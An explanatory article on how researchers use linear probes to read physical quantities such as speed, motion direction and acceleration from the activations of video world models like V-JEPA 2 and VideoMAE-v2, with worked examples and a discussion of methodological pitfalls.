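# Reading position, direction and speed from the internal activations of video world models

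## Video world models and the question of what they represent

A video world model is a neural network trained on large amounts of video. Its builders hope that its internal state comes to capture what a scene consists of and how it changes. Some video world models are encoders, which turn a whole video into a set of internal features that other programs can use. Examples are V-JEPA 2, from Meta, and VideoMAE-v2, from Nanjing University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Others are generators, which produce new video. Wan 2.1, CogVideoX and Open-Sora 2.0 are generators that use a design called a diffusion transformer.

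Networks of both families can handle a ball rolling across a floor, although generated video still often breaks basic physical constraints. A network might represent the ball's speed and direction in its internal activations, much as a physics simulator stores these values and updates them from frame to frame. Or it might instead rely on a huge stock of familiar pixel patterns, in which a ball on a floor tends to appear a little further along in the next frame. Both methods would produce much the same output in everyday scenes, so watching the output is not enough to tell which one a network uses.

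*Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in generators, and *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studies it in encoders. The second paper adds an intermediate possibility, that the information is present but spread over many activations and tied to one task, with no compact variable that the network reuses elsewhere. Both papers examine the network's activations, mostly with linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to predict a known quantity.

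Researchers disagree about whether video generators are world models. OpenAI argued in *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) that scaling them up is a promising path towards general simulators of the physical world, and Kneifl and colleagues call today's generators natural candidates for the role. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-author of V-JEPA 2, argues in LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026) that a world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, and that it must do so in an abstract space because pixels contain too much unpredictable detail. The V-JEPA 2 encoder alone doesn't meet this definition either, because it doesn't take actions as input. Its developers, Assran, Bardes and colleagues, describe in *V-JEPA 2* (2025) how they trained a separate predictor on top of the encoder to take actions into account, using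 less than 62 hours of robot video.

### From video to tokens and activations

All five of these models are transformers, which operate on a list of vectors, so the video must first be converted into one. V-JEPA 2 cuts a clip into small blocks, each covering two frames and 16 by 16 pixels. Joseph and colleagues gave it clips of 16 frames at 224 by 224 pixels, which divide into 8 time steps of 14 by 14 blocks, or 1,568 blocks in total. A learned linear map turns the colour values of each block into one vector, called a token, which has 1,024 numbers in the Large version of V-JEPA 2. The same 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels would give 2,048 tokens.

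A ball 32 pixels across touches between four and nine of the 196 patches at any time step. The other tokens initially contain only floor and background.

The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 24 of them in V-JEPA 2 Large. Each layer does two things. Its attention step lets every token collect information from the other tokens, and its second step, a small network called an MLP, processes each token separately. Neither step overwrites the token. Each adds its result to what is already there. Writing $h_\ell$ for the tokens on entry to layer $\ell$, and leaving out some rescaling,

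$$u_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{Attention}_\ell(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = u_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(u_\ell).$$

This running sum is the residual stream, and the numbers in it are the activations that most of the probing studies use. One layer of V-JEPA 2 Large holds about 1.6 million activations for one clip. Larger versions have more layers, so researchers compare networks by relative depth, the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

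Each token keeps its position in the sequence through every layer, so the token for the lower left corner at the first time step is still in the same slot at the last layer. But attention spans the whole clip, so after a few layers that token may contain information about a ball that never came near the corner. Researchers therefore have to measure where in the frame a quantity is represented rather than infer it from the token layout alone.

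### Three training tasks

None of the three training tasks uses speed or direction labels, so if a network represents either quantity, it does so because that helps with the task it was trained on.

V-JEPA 2 learns by filling in the features of hidden patches. The encoder receives a clip from which some of the patches are missing. A second network, the predictor, takes the encoder's output together with placeholder vectors that mark the missing places, and produces a guess at the features there. The target for that guess comes from a slowly updated copy of the encoder that sees the complete clip. Training minimises the absolute difference between the two:

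$$\left\lVert P(\Delta_y, E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \right\rVert_1,$$

where $x$ is the clip with gaps, $y$ the full clip, $\Delta_y$ the placeholders, $E$ the encoder, $P$ the predictor and $\bar{E}$ the slow copy. There is an obvious way to cheat, which is for the encoder to output the same vector whatever it receives, so that prediction becomes trivial. The slow copy, which the training step does not adjust directly, guards against that. Assran and colleagues trained on more than a million hours of video. Their reason for predicting features instead of pixels is that a network can then keep what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and ignore the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

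VideoMAE-v2 is also trained to fill in missing parts of a video, but it predicts pixels. Training hides about 90% of the tokens from the encoder, and a lighter network, the decoder, reconstructs the missing pixel values from what remains (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023, *VideoMAE V2*). The loss is the mean squared error on those pixels. To save computation, the second version's decoder reconstructs only some of the hidden blocks. Researchers who probe the model use only the encoder, which in the largest version has 40 layers and about a billion parameters. Training on pixels rewards the network for retaining visual detail.

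A diffusion transformer learns to remove noise from compressed video. A separate network, the autoencoder (VAE), handles the compression. One half turns a clip into a smaller array of numbers, and the other half expands such an array back into a video. In the three generators that Kneifl and colleagues studied, the autoencoder encodes the first frame alone and each following group of four frames together, and it shrinks height and width by a factor of eight. A clip of 17 frames at 480 by 832 pixels becomes 5 latent frames of 60 by 104. This compressed array, before noise is added, is the clean latent. The transformer's tokens are patches of the latent, so a single token already draws on several video frames and may contain some information about motion before the transformer processes it.

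During training, a clean latent $z_0$ gets mixed with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \varepsilon.$$

The two weights $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set the noise level, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noisy version to the clean one at every level from almost clean to almost pure noise. Kneifl and colleagues express the noise level as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. At 0 dB, signal and noise have equal power. At −40 dB, the noise has ten thousand times the power of the signal, and hardly any of the video is left. To generate a clip, the model starts from pure noise and takes many small steps towards a clean latent, guided by a text or a first frame. The autoencoder then turns that latent into video.

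Generators are harder to probe than encoders because they have a separate set of activations for each noise level, rather than one set per video. A quantity may be readable at some noise levels and not at others. Joseph and colleagues gave this as their reason for leaving generators out.

### The physical variables

An object's position is a pair of coordinates $(x, y)$ in the image. Its velocity is the change in position per frame, again a pair, $(v_x, v_y)$. That is the Cartesian form. The polar form describes the same motion by a length and an angle: the speed

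$$r = \sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$$

and the motion direction $\theta$, the heading for which $v_x = r\cos\theta$ and $v_y = r\sin\theta$. A ball that moves 3 pixels right and 4 pixels up in each frame has velocity (3, 4), a speed of 5 pixels per frame and a direction of about 53 degrees. Acceleration is the change in velocity per frame. It too has a Cartesian form, $(a_x, a_y)$, and a magnitude with a direction of its own. Gravity near the ground is the special case of a constant downward acceleration, and its strength is a single number.

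The Cartesian and polar forms of velocity carry the same information, but they can give different results when researchers test a network. A ball rolling left at 5 pixels per frame and one rolling right at 5 have the same speed and opposite $v_x$. If a network encoded speed but not direction, a test for $v_x$ would give poor results without showing why. Joseph and colleagues used the polar form to separate speed from direction. Direction also wraps around, so 359 degrees and 1 degree are close together.

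A single frame can show an object's position but, motion blur aside, not its velocity or acceleration. Measuring velocity takes at least two frames, and acceleration at least three. A network that represents either must therefore have combined information over time, whether within one two-frame block or across many blocks.

### Possible and impossible videos

Before anyone probed these networks for speed or direction, researchers tested them with plausibility judgments: given two closely matched videos, which one is physically impossible? The idea comes from developmental psychology. Infants look longer at a scene that violates what they expect, and psychologists take the longer look as a sign that the infant had an expectation. Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018), in *IntPhys 2019*, carried the method over to machines with a set of computer-rendered films called IntPhys. It covers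 three principles:

- *Object permanence.* One object stands behind a screen, and when the screen comes down there are two.
- *Shape constancy.* A cube turns into a cone.
- *Spatio-temporal continuity.* An object vanishes in one place and reappears in another without having crossed the space between.

The films come in sets of four. For object permanence, a set combines two beginnings (one object or two) with two endings (one object or two), and a raised screen hides the objects in between. Two of the combinations are possible and two are not. Across the set, the possible and impossible films consist of exactly the same frames, so a system cannot tell them apart by judging frames one at a time and has to use their order.

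A predictive model can be tested this way without extra training. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested the first V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. They showed it the opening frames of a window of film, had it predict the features of the frames that follow, and measured the distance between the predicted features and those of the actual frames. They call this distance surprise. They repeated the measurement, moving the window two frames at a time, then averaged the surprise over each film and took the film with the higher average to be the impossible one. The procedure used no probe or labelled examples.

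V-JEPA picked the right video in 98% of IntPhys pairs, where guessing gives 50%. It scored 66% on GRASP, which has simulated scenes and covers more principles, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which has filmed scenes. VideoMAE-v2, tested the same way but on its pixel predictions, scored only slightly above networks with random weights. So did two multimodal language models of the time, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to answer in words. V-JEPA models trained on 128 hours of distinct video still scored above 70% on every IntPhys principle.

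The average combines very different results for different principles. On GRASP, smaller trained V-JEPA models scored 98% against 58% for untrained ones when an object lacked support, and 75% against 55% for gravity. Garrido and colleagues found no significant gain for solidity (objects do not pass through each other) or collisions, both of which involve interactions between objects. The figures are something of a best case, because the researchers chose the number of opening frames that gave the highest score for each principle, though they report that fixing the number lowers V-JEPA's scores only slightly.

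Later results make it unclear how much physics the 98% reflects. *IntPhys 2* (2025) introduced a follow-up test with more complex scenes, and *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) reports that vision models often performed at chance on it while people scored nearly perfectly. There are also problems with using prediction error to measure physical surprise. In *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) rendered a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. In some clips the sphere stops at platform height, and in others it keeps falling. Stopping is physically possible only above the platform, and falling further is possible only above the opening. V-JEPA 2's average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so it depended on how the sphere moved and not on whether anything was there to stop it. In a separate test, shifting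 the colours of a whole clip lowered the error, although the physics had not changed.

This problem only partly affects IntPhys, because its possible and impossible videos share their frames, so differences in appearance cancel out. The 98% result is solid for IntPhys, but it is weak evidence that prediction error detects physically impossible events in general.

Averaging error over a whole video also complicates interpretation, because a correct verdict can rest on errors in a part of the picture where nothing impossible happened. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (Xu and Cai, 2026) compared the usual average with the error at only the place and time of the violation. In one test, early in the training of a small V-JEPA model, the two measures gave different verdicts on 28.7% of pairs. By the end of training, they agreed about 89% of the time.

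A low score is also hard to interpret, because a network can contain information that its pixel predictions don't reveal. VideoMAE-v2 nearly failed the surprise test, but classifiers that Joseph and colleagues fitted to the activations inside its largest version could distinguish possible IntPhys films from impossible ones.

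## How a physical variable is read from activations

Joseph and colleagues fitted classifiers to VideoMAE-v2 that gave a yes-or-no answer about a whole video. The same method can recover a number, such as a ball's speed, if the researcher has the true value for every video. The researcher renders videos with known physics, runs the network on them without changing its weights, and saves the activations at each layer. The researcher then fits a probe to predict the true value from these activations, and scores it only on videos that were not used to fit it.

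### Videos with exact labels

Real footage is rarely labeled with the speed of every object, so both main studies used physics simulators, which log each object's position and velocity frame by frame. Joseph and colleagues rendered a single ball with Kubric, a tool that combines a physics engine with a 3D renderer. Kneifl and colleagues rendered three kinds of scene with the Genesis simulator.

| Data set | Videos | What varies | Main quantities to predict |
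|---|---|---|---|
| Kubric, constant velocity | 392 | 8 motion directions, 7 speeds (1 to 7 m/s), 7 start positions | velocity, speed, motion direction |
| Kubric, accelerating | 280 | 8 motion directions, 5 accelerations (2 to 10 m/s²), 7 start positions | acceleration and its magnitude |
| Genesis, rolling | 200 | speed, motion direction, start position, ball size and colour | speed, motion direction |
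| Genesis, collision | 200 | masses, speeds, motion directions, time and angle of impact | total momentum, angle between the two paths before contact |
| Genesis, projectile | 200 | strength of gravity, launch velocity, start position, ball size and colour | strength of gravity, launch angle |

A Kubric clip lasts 16 frames, or two thirds of a second. The camera points straight down at a frictionless floor, and the ball is always the same size. In the constant-velocity clips, no force acts on the ball once it is moving. In the accelerating clips, the ball starts at rest and a constant force pushes it in a straight line.

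The videos cover only eight directions, 45 degrees apart, with seven videos for each combination of direction and speed. Unless the researcher holds out whole combinations, a test video will usually share its direction and speed with several training videos, so the scores mostly measure how well the probe handles new start positions. In the data set with accelerating balls, every ball starts from rest, so its acceleration is proportional to its average speed. A probe trained on acceleration there could equally well be reading speed or distance travelled.

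The Genesis clips run for 81 frames, about 3.4 seconds, with speeds and directions drawn from continuous ranges. Gravity in the projectile scenes is between 0.14 and 0.26 m/s², far below Earth's 9.81, so that the ball stays in the air for the whole clip. Kneifl and colleagues calculated the collision and projectile paths from exact formulas because rigid contacts in Genesis lose too much energy for an elastic collision.

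Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is normally invisible. A hollow ball and a solid one of the same size and colour, rolling at the same speed, produce the same video but have different momentum, so no probe could get both right. Kneifl and colleagues solved this by giving all balls the same density:

$$m = m_{\text{ref}} \left( \frac{r}{r_{\text{ref}}} \right)^3.$$

Here $r$ is the ball's radius. A ball twice as wide has eight times the mass, so its size partly predicts its momentum. Kneifl and colleagues report a correlation of 0.71 between total mass and the magnitude of momentum, which means that mass alone accounts for about half of the variance. A good momentum score is therefore weaker evidence that the activations encode motion than a good speed score.

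### From a clip to one vector

Each layer of V-JEPA 2 Large gives 1,568 tokens per clip. For generators, researchers must also choose a noise level. Kneifl and colleagues add noise to the rendered video and run the model once. Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, instead run the model's sampler backwards from the clean video.

The next step reduces the tokens to a manageable number of inputs. The usual way is to average them:

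$$\bar h_\ell = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\ell,i},$$

where $h_{\ell,i}$ is token $i$ at layer $\ell$ and $N$ is the number of tokens. For V-JEPA 2 Large this turns 1.6 million numbers into 1,024. A probe fitted on this average is a pooled readout. An object-region readout averages only the tokens that cover the object. Kneifl and colleagues take those inside a disc 1.5 times the object's radius, and the simulator supplies its position.

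Averaging over the whole clip suits quantities that stay constant, such as gravity. For a quantity that changes, such as a ball's speed before and after a collision, Kneifl and colleagues average the activations over space only, so each time step becomes a separate example. One step covers several video frames, so they average the true value over the same frames.

In scenes with two balls, the average of the balls' vectors can still carry information about total momentum, because total momentum is a sum. The angle between their paths depends on how one ball's motion relates to the other's, and averaging mixes the two. Kneifl and colleagues therefore concatenate the two vectors to read the angle.

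### Fitting and scoring a probe

On the pooled vector, a linear probe's weighted sum, with a constant added, is

$$\hat y = w \cdot \bar h_\ell + b.$$

A linear probe for V-JEPA 2 Large has 1,024 weights and one constant per quantity. Researchers fit a separate probe at every layer they study to see how the score changes from the first layer to the last. They prefer linear probes because a weighted sum can do little computation, so a high score suggests that the network did the computation. Joseph and colleagues also fitted stronger, nonlinear probes that keep the tokens separate.

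The weights should make the errors small on the training videos without becoming large themselves. Ridge regression, which Kneifl and colleagues used, minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( y_i - w \cdot \bar h_i - b \right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 ,$$

where $y_i$ is the true value for video $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on large weights. Suppose that two activations are exact copies of each other and that the correct total weight is 1. Without the penalty, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 fit as well as 1,000 and −999, but the second pair would turn the slightest difference between the copies into a huge error. The penalty selects the first pair. Kneifl and colleagues rescale all activations to the same spread beforehand, because otherwise the penalty would depend on the units of each activation. Joseph and colleagues fitted their probes by gradient descent with weight decay, which also shrinks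 the weights, and tried 20 combinations of learning rate and decay.

The score is R², calculated on held-out videos:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2}.$$

The denominator is the total squared error from always guessing the mean, $\bar y$. If three balls have speeds of 1, 3 and 5, guessing 3 each time gives a squared error of 8. A probe that predicts 2, 3 and 4 has a squared error of 2, so its R² is 0.75. A probe that predicts 5, 3 and 1 has a squared error of 32 and an R² of −3, even though its predictions have a correlation of −1 with the true speeds.

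### Why an angle needs two targets

The directions 359 degrees and 1 degree are almost the same, but as plain numbers they are 358 apart. If two videos with these directions produce almost identical activations, as they should, a probe trained on raw degrees has to give nearly the same answer for both. The answer with the smallest squared error is 180, the opposite direction.

The remedy is to predict the sine and the cosine of the angle, each with its own set of weights. For 359 degrees the pair is (−0.017, 1.000), and for 1 degree it is (0.017, 1.000), so neighbouring directions now have neighbouring targets. The average of the two pairs points to 0 degrees, as it should. A standard function recovers the angle from the two predictions:

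$$\hat\theta = \mathrm{atan2}\left( \widehat{\sin\theta}, \widehat{\cos\theta} \right).$$

Joseph and colleagues used this method for motion direction, and Kneifl and colleagues used the equivalent unit vector. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) applied it to models that control simulated pendulums and robot arms. They measured error as the shortest angle around the circle, so random guessing is off by 90 degrees on average.

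Direction predictions can score well on angular error but poorly on R². Sine and cosine predictions of (0.02, 0.02) and (0.71, 0.71) both give 45 degrees, so they have the same angular error, but the first is close to no prediction at all. R² on the sine and cosine penalises such weak output.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. A ball moves along a row of five patches over two frames. Each patch has one token per frame, for a total of ten. Each token is a single number, 1 if the ball is in that patch in that frame and 0 if not.

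| Clip | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Displacement | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 | +2 | 2 |
| B | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | −2 | 2 |
| C | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 |

Write $a_{t,i}$ for the token at frame $t$ and patch $i$. The ball's displacement is its place in frame 2 minus its place in frame 1:

$$d = \sum_{i=1}^{5} i\, a_{2,i} - \sum_{i=1}^{5} i\, a_{1,i}.$$

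The displacement is a weighted sum of the ten tokens, with weights −1 to −5 for the first frame and +1 to +5 for the second. For clip A, the sum is 4 − 2 = 2. So a linear probe can read displacement perfectly from tokens that record only the ball's position, even if no part of the network has computed motion. To do this, the probe needs a separate weight for each place and time.

Speed is different. Add clips A and B token by token, and the result is the same as adding C and D. Any linear probe must therefore give A and B the same total prediction as C and D. But the speeds of A and B add up to 4 and those of C and D to 0, so no choice of weights can be right for all four clips. The best a linear probe can do is to predict 1 every time, for an R² of 0. To make speed linearly readable, something must first apply a nonlinear step, such as

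$$|d| = \max(0, d) + \max(0, -d).$$

A transformer's MLP can compute this kind of function.

The same asymmetry appears in two dimensions. Suppose a layer held exact values of $v_x$ and $v_y$ for the Kubric constant-velocity clips and nothing else about their motion. A linear probe for speed would have an R² of 0, because opposite velocities have the same speed. A linear probe for the sine and cosine of the motion direction would reach 0.80. It would fall short of 1 because faster balls have larger velocity components even when the direction is the same. A direction score of 0.80 on these clips could therefore come from velocity alone, but a clearly positive speed score would require the layer to hold more than $v_x$ and $v_y$.

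Pooling discards information that depends on which token holds a value, but it keeps what the tokens themselves contain. The average of the ten tokens is 0.2 for every clip in the table, so a probe cannot recover the ball's position, displacement or speed from it. If the network has written the displacement into the two tokens that contain the ball, the averages become 0.4 for clip A, −0.4 for clip B and 0 for C and D, and a probe with a weight of 5 recovers the displacement exactly.

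Averaging over all tokens still dilutes the displacement signal. In the example, two of ten tokens carry the displacement, but a 32-pixel ball in V-JEPA 2's input covers at most about 5% of the patches at any time step. The remaining tokens add their own variation to the average. An object-region readout leaves them out, and in the example it would give 2 for clip A.

Averaging can also remove time order. If each ball token held only its patch number, clips A and B would both average (2 + 4)/10 = 0.6. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) states the general rule that a linear readout of a time average cannot distinguish two videos that contain the same frames in a different order.

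A ball's average position can be mistaken for information about its velocity. In the Kubric data, the balls start within 2 metres of the centre and the fastest travel about 4.4 metres, so a ball that rolls right spends most of its time further to the right. If all the balls stayed in view, their average horizontal position would predict 42% of the variance in $v_x$ without any information about motion. An R² of 0.4 for $v_x$ on those clips could therefore reflect only where the balls were.

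### Keeping the test honest

Treating each time step as a separate example turns 200 clips into thousands of examples that are far from independent. Wan 2.1 gives 21 time steps per clip, and neighbouring steps have nearly the same activations and often the same label. A random split would put steps from the same clip in both the training and test sets, so the probe could score well by recognising the clip. Kneifl and colleagues therefore split by video. They divide the clips into five groups, fit on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until every group has been the test set. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider likewise keep whole episodes together. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (2026) also splits by video, setting aside 5% of 1,024 videos to test a probe that predicts the position of coloured blocks at each time step.

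Joseph and colleagues also used five groups, with grouped cross-validation to keep related examples on the same side of each split. Which examples count as related depends on the data. Ghorbani, who worked with models that generate human movement from text, grouped examples by prompt because four versions of "a person jumps forward" resemble one another.

Choosing settings can also leak information from the test videos. If a researcher tries many penalties and reports the one that does best on those videos, the score will be slightly too high. Kneifl and colleagues avoid this by choosing $\lambda$ and the rescaling using only the training groups.

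A researcher can check the whole procedure by shuffling the labels across videos. Kneifl and colleagues gave each clip another clip's speed or gravity, then refitted every probe 50 times with the same groups and penalty search. The mean R² was −0.056. It is slightly below zero because a probe fitted to noise makes predictions that vary randomly, and these are less accurate than predicting the mean every time. A clearly positive value would have indicated a leak between training and test data.

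With a few hundred videos, a result a few points above chance may be luck, so the spread of the shuffled results matters as well as their mean. Ghorbani ran 1,000 shuffles of a plausibility test on 360 IntPhys videos, in which the probe has to score the possible video of each pair higher. The mean accuracy was 49.9%, but one shuffle in twenty reached 56.7% or more.

Shuffling the labels cannot show whether a probe relies on a cue that correlates with the true label. If all the fast balls were red, a probe could score well on speed by reading only colour. Shuffling would break the labels' link to both colour and speed, so the score would drop to zero whichever one the probe read. Only the design of the videos can rule this out, which is why Kneifl and colleagues draw colour at random and why all the Kubric balls have the same size.

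### Control tasks and baselines

A different concern is how much the probe learns by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied this in ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to name each word's part of speech. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with such tags, so a probe can only succeed by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

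$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the neural network could have memorised most of its answers. This is one of the better arguments for linear probes, though they memorise a good deal too, since the linear probe still scored 71.2% on the control.

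Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, agree that probes need controls but object to control tasks, because the ideal solution is a lookup table that returns the tag stored for each word, which makes the task quite unlike a natural one. The objection is stronger for video, because a clip of a rolling ball contains no obvious counterpart to a word that recurs across sentences. The nearest equivalent in the Genesis clips might be to give each of the ten ball colours a made-up speed. A probe could predict those speeds on new clips if the ball's colour was readable from the activations, so the control would mainly measure how well the activations preserve appearance.

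Joseph and colleagues also tested whether the depth at which motion direction becomes readable is specific to motion. They ran the same layer-by-layer probes on object counting, image classification, the recognition of everyday actions, and the detection of videos with shuffled frames. If object counts became readable at the same depth as motion direction, that depth would reflect something general about the network.

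A high score also needs a baseline, because a network can pass on information that was already plain in its input. Belinkov (2021) notes in the review *Probing Classifiers* that probes can decode a significant amount even from random features. The network's contribution is the margin by which its score exceeds that of a simpler representation. For this reason, Kneifl and colleagues fit a matching probe to the generator's own input, averaged over the same tokens.

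### More activations than videos

The Kubric constant-velocity set has 392 clips, and each round of a five-group test leaves about 314 for fitting. The pooled vector has 1,024 numbers, so a linear probe has more weights than training clips and can generally match any labels on those clips, including shuffled ones.

Different sets of weights can fit the training videos exactly and still give different predictions for a new video. For example, suppose two training videos have activations (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) and true speeds of 3 and 7. With no constant term, the weights (3, 7, 0) and (0, 4, 3) both fit exactly. For a new video with activations (1, 1, 0), the first set predicts a speed of 10 and the second a speed of 4, and the training data don't determine which is right. The ridge penalty is lower for the second set, whose squared weights add up to 25 instead of 58. Choosing smaller weights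 is only a reasonable guess, though, and has to be tested on held-out videos.

Researchers pool activations because they have too few videos to fit a probe to a full layer. A probe with a separate weight for every number in a layer of V-JEPA 2 Large could in principle use the place and time of every token, as in the worked example, but it would have 1.6 million weights, far too many to determine from 392 clips. Kneifl and colleagues found that such full-resolution probes failed for most quantities with the number of videos they had.

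Training a probe on too few videos can also lower its score enough to reverse a comparison. In a pilot study, Ghorbani compared two ways of predicting how well balanced a generated human figure would be. One used a single number, the balance calculated from the model's running guess at the finished movement, and the other used a linear probe on 512 activations. With 64 prompts, 12 of them held out, the single number scored 0.832 and the probe 0.814. In a larger experiment, the probe began to score higher somewhere between 52 and 100 training prompts. This was because it had more examples from which to find its weights, not because the activations had improved. The same could happen in a comparison between two layers of one network, since a probe would need more videos to find a quantity spread thinly over many activations than one that stands out in a few.

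## At what depth encoders make speed and motion direction readable

Joseph and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of V-JEPA 2 in three sizes (Large, Huge and Giant) and of VideoMAE-v2 Giant. On the Kubric clips, a linear probe could predict speed and the magnitude of acceleration from the first layers onward. Motion direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way in, around layer 8 of 24 in V-JEPA 2 Large. The physics-related signals peaked shortly afterwards, near the middle of the network, and weakened towards the output. Joseph and colleagues call the layers where the change happens the Physics Emergence Zone.

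The pattern appeared both in an encoder trained to predict features and in one trained to reconstruct pixels, so it doesn't depend on either training task.

### Speed before direction

A simulator stores the two components of velocity and calculates speed from them. If an encoder worked this way, direction would become readable before speed, the opposite of the observed order. On these clips, a linear probe on a layer that held only $v_x$ and $v_y$ would reach an R² of about 0.80 for direction and 0 for speed. The early layers therefore probably don't derive speed from a velocity vector, or at least not from one that remains after averaging over all tokens.

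A simpler way to estimate speed is to measure how much of the image changes between frames. The Kubric ball is 60 centimetres across and moves 4 centimetres per frame at the lowest speed and 29 at the highest. The strip of floor it newly covers in each frame is nearly seven times as large at the highest speed as at the lowest, and its area is the same whichever way the ball rolls. Each V-JEPA 2 token starts out with two frames of video, so the first layer could already compute how much a patch changed between them, and the average change over all tokens would rise with speed. Direction is harder to compute because the network has to relate the side where the ball appears to the side where it disappears. This mechanism is speculative, but it would explain why speed becomes readable in such early layers.

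Some information about speed can be read without a video encoder. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish short clips of people handling objects from half-speed versions of the same clips, a task where guessing gives 50%. A probe on V-JEPA 2.1 Large, a successor to V-JEPA 2, scored 81.2%. A probe on SigLIP, an image encoder that processes every frame separately, scored 73.5% when it had access to the token positions. A probe could therefore achieve most of the improvement over guessing by comparing separate frames, with no motion computed inside the encoder.

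### What the early acceleration signal implies

In the Kubric results, acceleration becomes readable no later than speed. This counts against the idea that the encoder follows the textbook method over successive layers, first subtracting neighbouring positions to get velocity, then subtracting neighbouring velocities to get acceleration. If it did, speed would become readable before acceleration.

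It doesn't count for much, though. Acceleration does not need velocity as an intermediate result. For an object at positions $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ in three successive frames,

$$v = x_2 - x_1, \qquad a = x_3 - 2x_2 + x_1.$$

Velocity and acceleration are both weighted sums of positions, and a single attention layer can combine positions from the whole clip. A network could therefore compute acceleration early and still represent it as a clean physical variable.

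A bigger problem is that every accelerating ball in the clips starts from rest, so a probe could be reading the distance travelled instead of the acceleration. A ball rolling at a steady 3.2 m/s would cover about 2 metres during the clip, the same as one accelerating from rest at 10 m/s². Such a probe would assign both balls an acceleration of 10 m/s², although the first ball's true acceleration is zero. Clips in which starting speed and acceleration vary independently would show whether the probe reads distance or acceleration. Without them, the early acceleration score is hard to distinguish from a second measurement of speed.

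### Plausibility judgments

Joseph and colleagues also trained probes to distinguish possible from impossible videos in IntPhys. In the early layers, the probes were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Their accuracy rose to 85–95% at roughly the depth where motion direction became readable. This accuracy depends on the setup, and V-JEPA 2 Large scored 78.3% as the baseline in a later experiment. But the rise occurred at the same depth for object permanence, shape constancy and spatio-temporal continuity.

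Smaller versions of VideoMAE-v2 showed no reliable rise, so the finding for pixel reconstruction rests on one large model. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026), a separate study of a 12-layer VideoMAE, fits with this. It reports a plausibility accuracy of 70.1% at the best layer, layer 5, and 69.8% at layer 0, where accuracy varied by several points between test groups. The paper describes the profile as consistent with a rise one third of the way through the network, but the numbers look flat, and two of the three best layers are at the very start.

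Joseph and colleagues used a different readout to confirm that the middle layers of V-JEPA 2 are the most useful for this task. They trained a predictor from scratch on the output of each layer of V-JEPA 2 Large, then ran the surprise test that Garrido and colleagues had used on the first V-JEPA. Predictors trained on the middle third of the encoder did best, ahead of those trained on the final layers. The predictor trained on layer 0 also did unexpectedly well, although simple probes had found little there, probably because a predictor is a sizeable network that can do much of the missing computation itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the decline near the output than for the rise a third of the way through the encoder.

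Joseph and colleagues suggest that the signals decline because the last layers serve the training task, which for V-JEPA 2 is predicting features. Predicting features doesn't necessarily require the network to keep information about individual objects.

### Control tasks

Three of the four control tasks did not show the characteristic rise a third of the way through V-JEPA 2 Large. These were counting objects, classifying ImageNet photographs, and recognising actions in Something-Something v2, a set of short clips of people handling everyday objects. In the fourth task, detecting videos with shuffled frames, the rise appeared at about the same depth as for direction and plausibility.

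These results rule out a general effect of depth, but they don't show that the zone is specific to physics. A network can detect shuffled frames without any knowledge of gravity or solid objects if it is sensitive to the usual order of frames. Joseph and colleagues similarly associate the zone with coherence across the whole clip in space and time, and argue that counting and action recognition can be done from single frames or short-range cues. The name "Physics Emergence Zone" is therefore narrower than the evidence supports.

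The argument about short-range cues applies better to object counting than to Something-Something. That data set has separate labels for pushing something from left to right and from right to left, and a network needs some information about motion direction to tell them apart. Such labels are a small minority, so the average over all actions could hide a late rise in their scores. Scoring the left-right labels alone at each layer would give a closer comparison.

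### Scenes with several objects

Only one ball moves in each Kubric clip, so it is always clear which object a motion signal belongs to. CLEVRER is a harder test because its rendered videos show objects of various shapes, colours and materials moving and colliding. Joseph and colleagues fitted a separate linear velocity probe for each of its 48 kinds of object.

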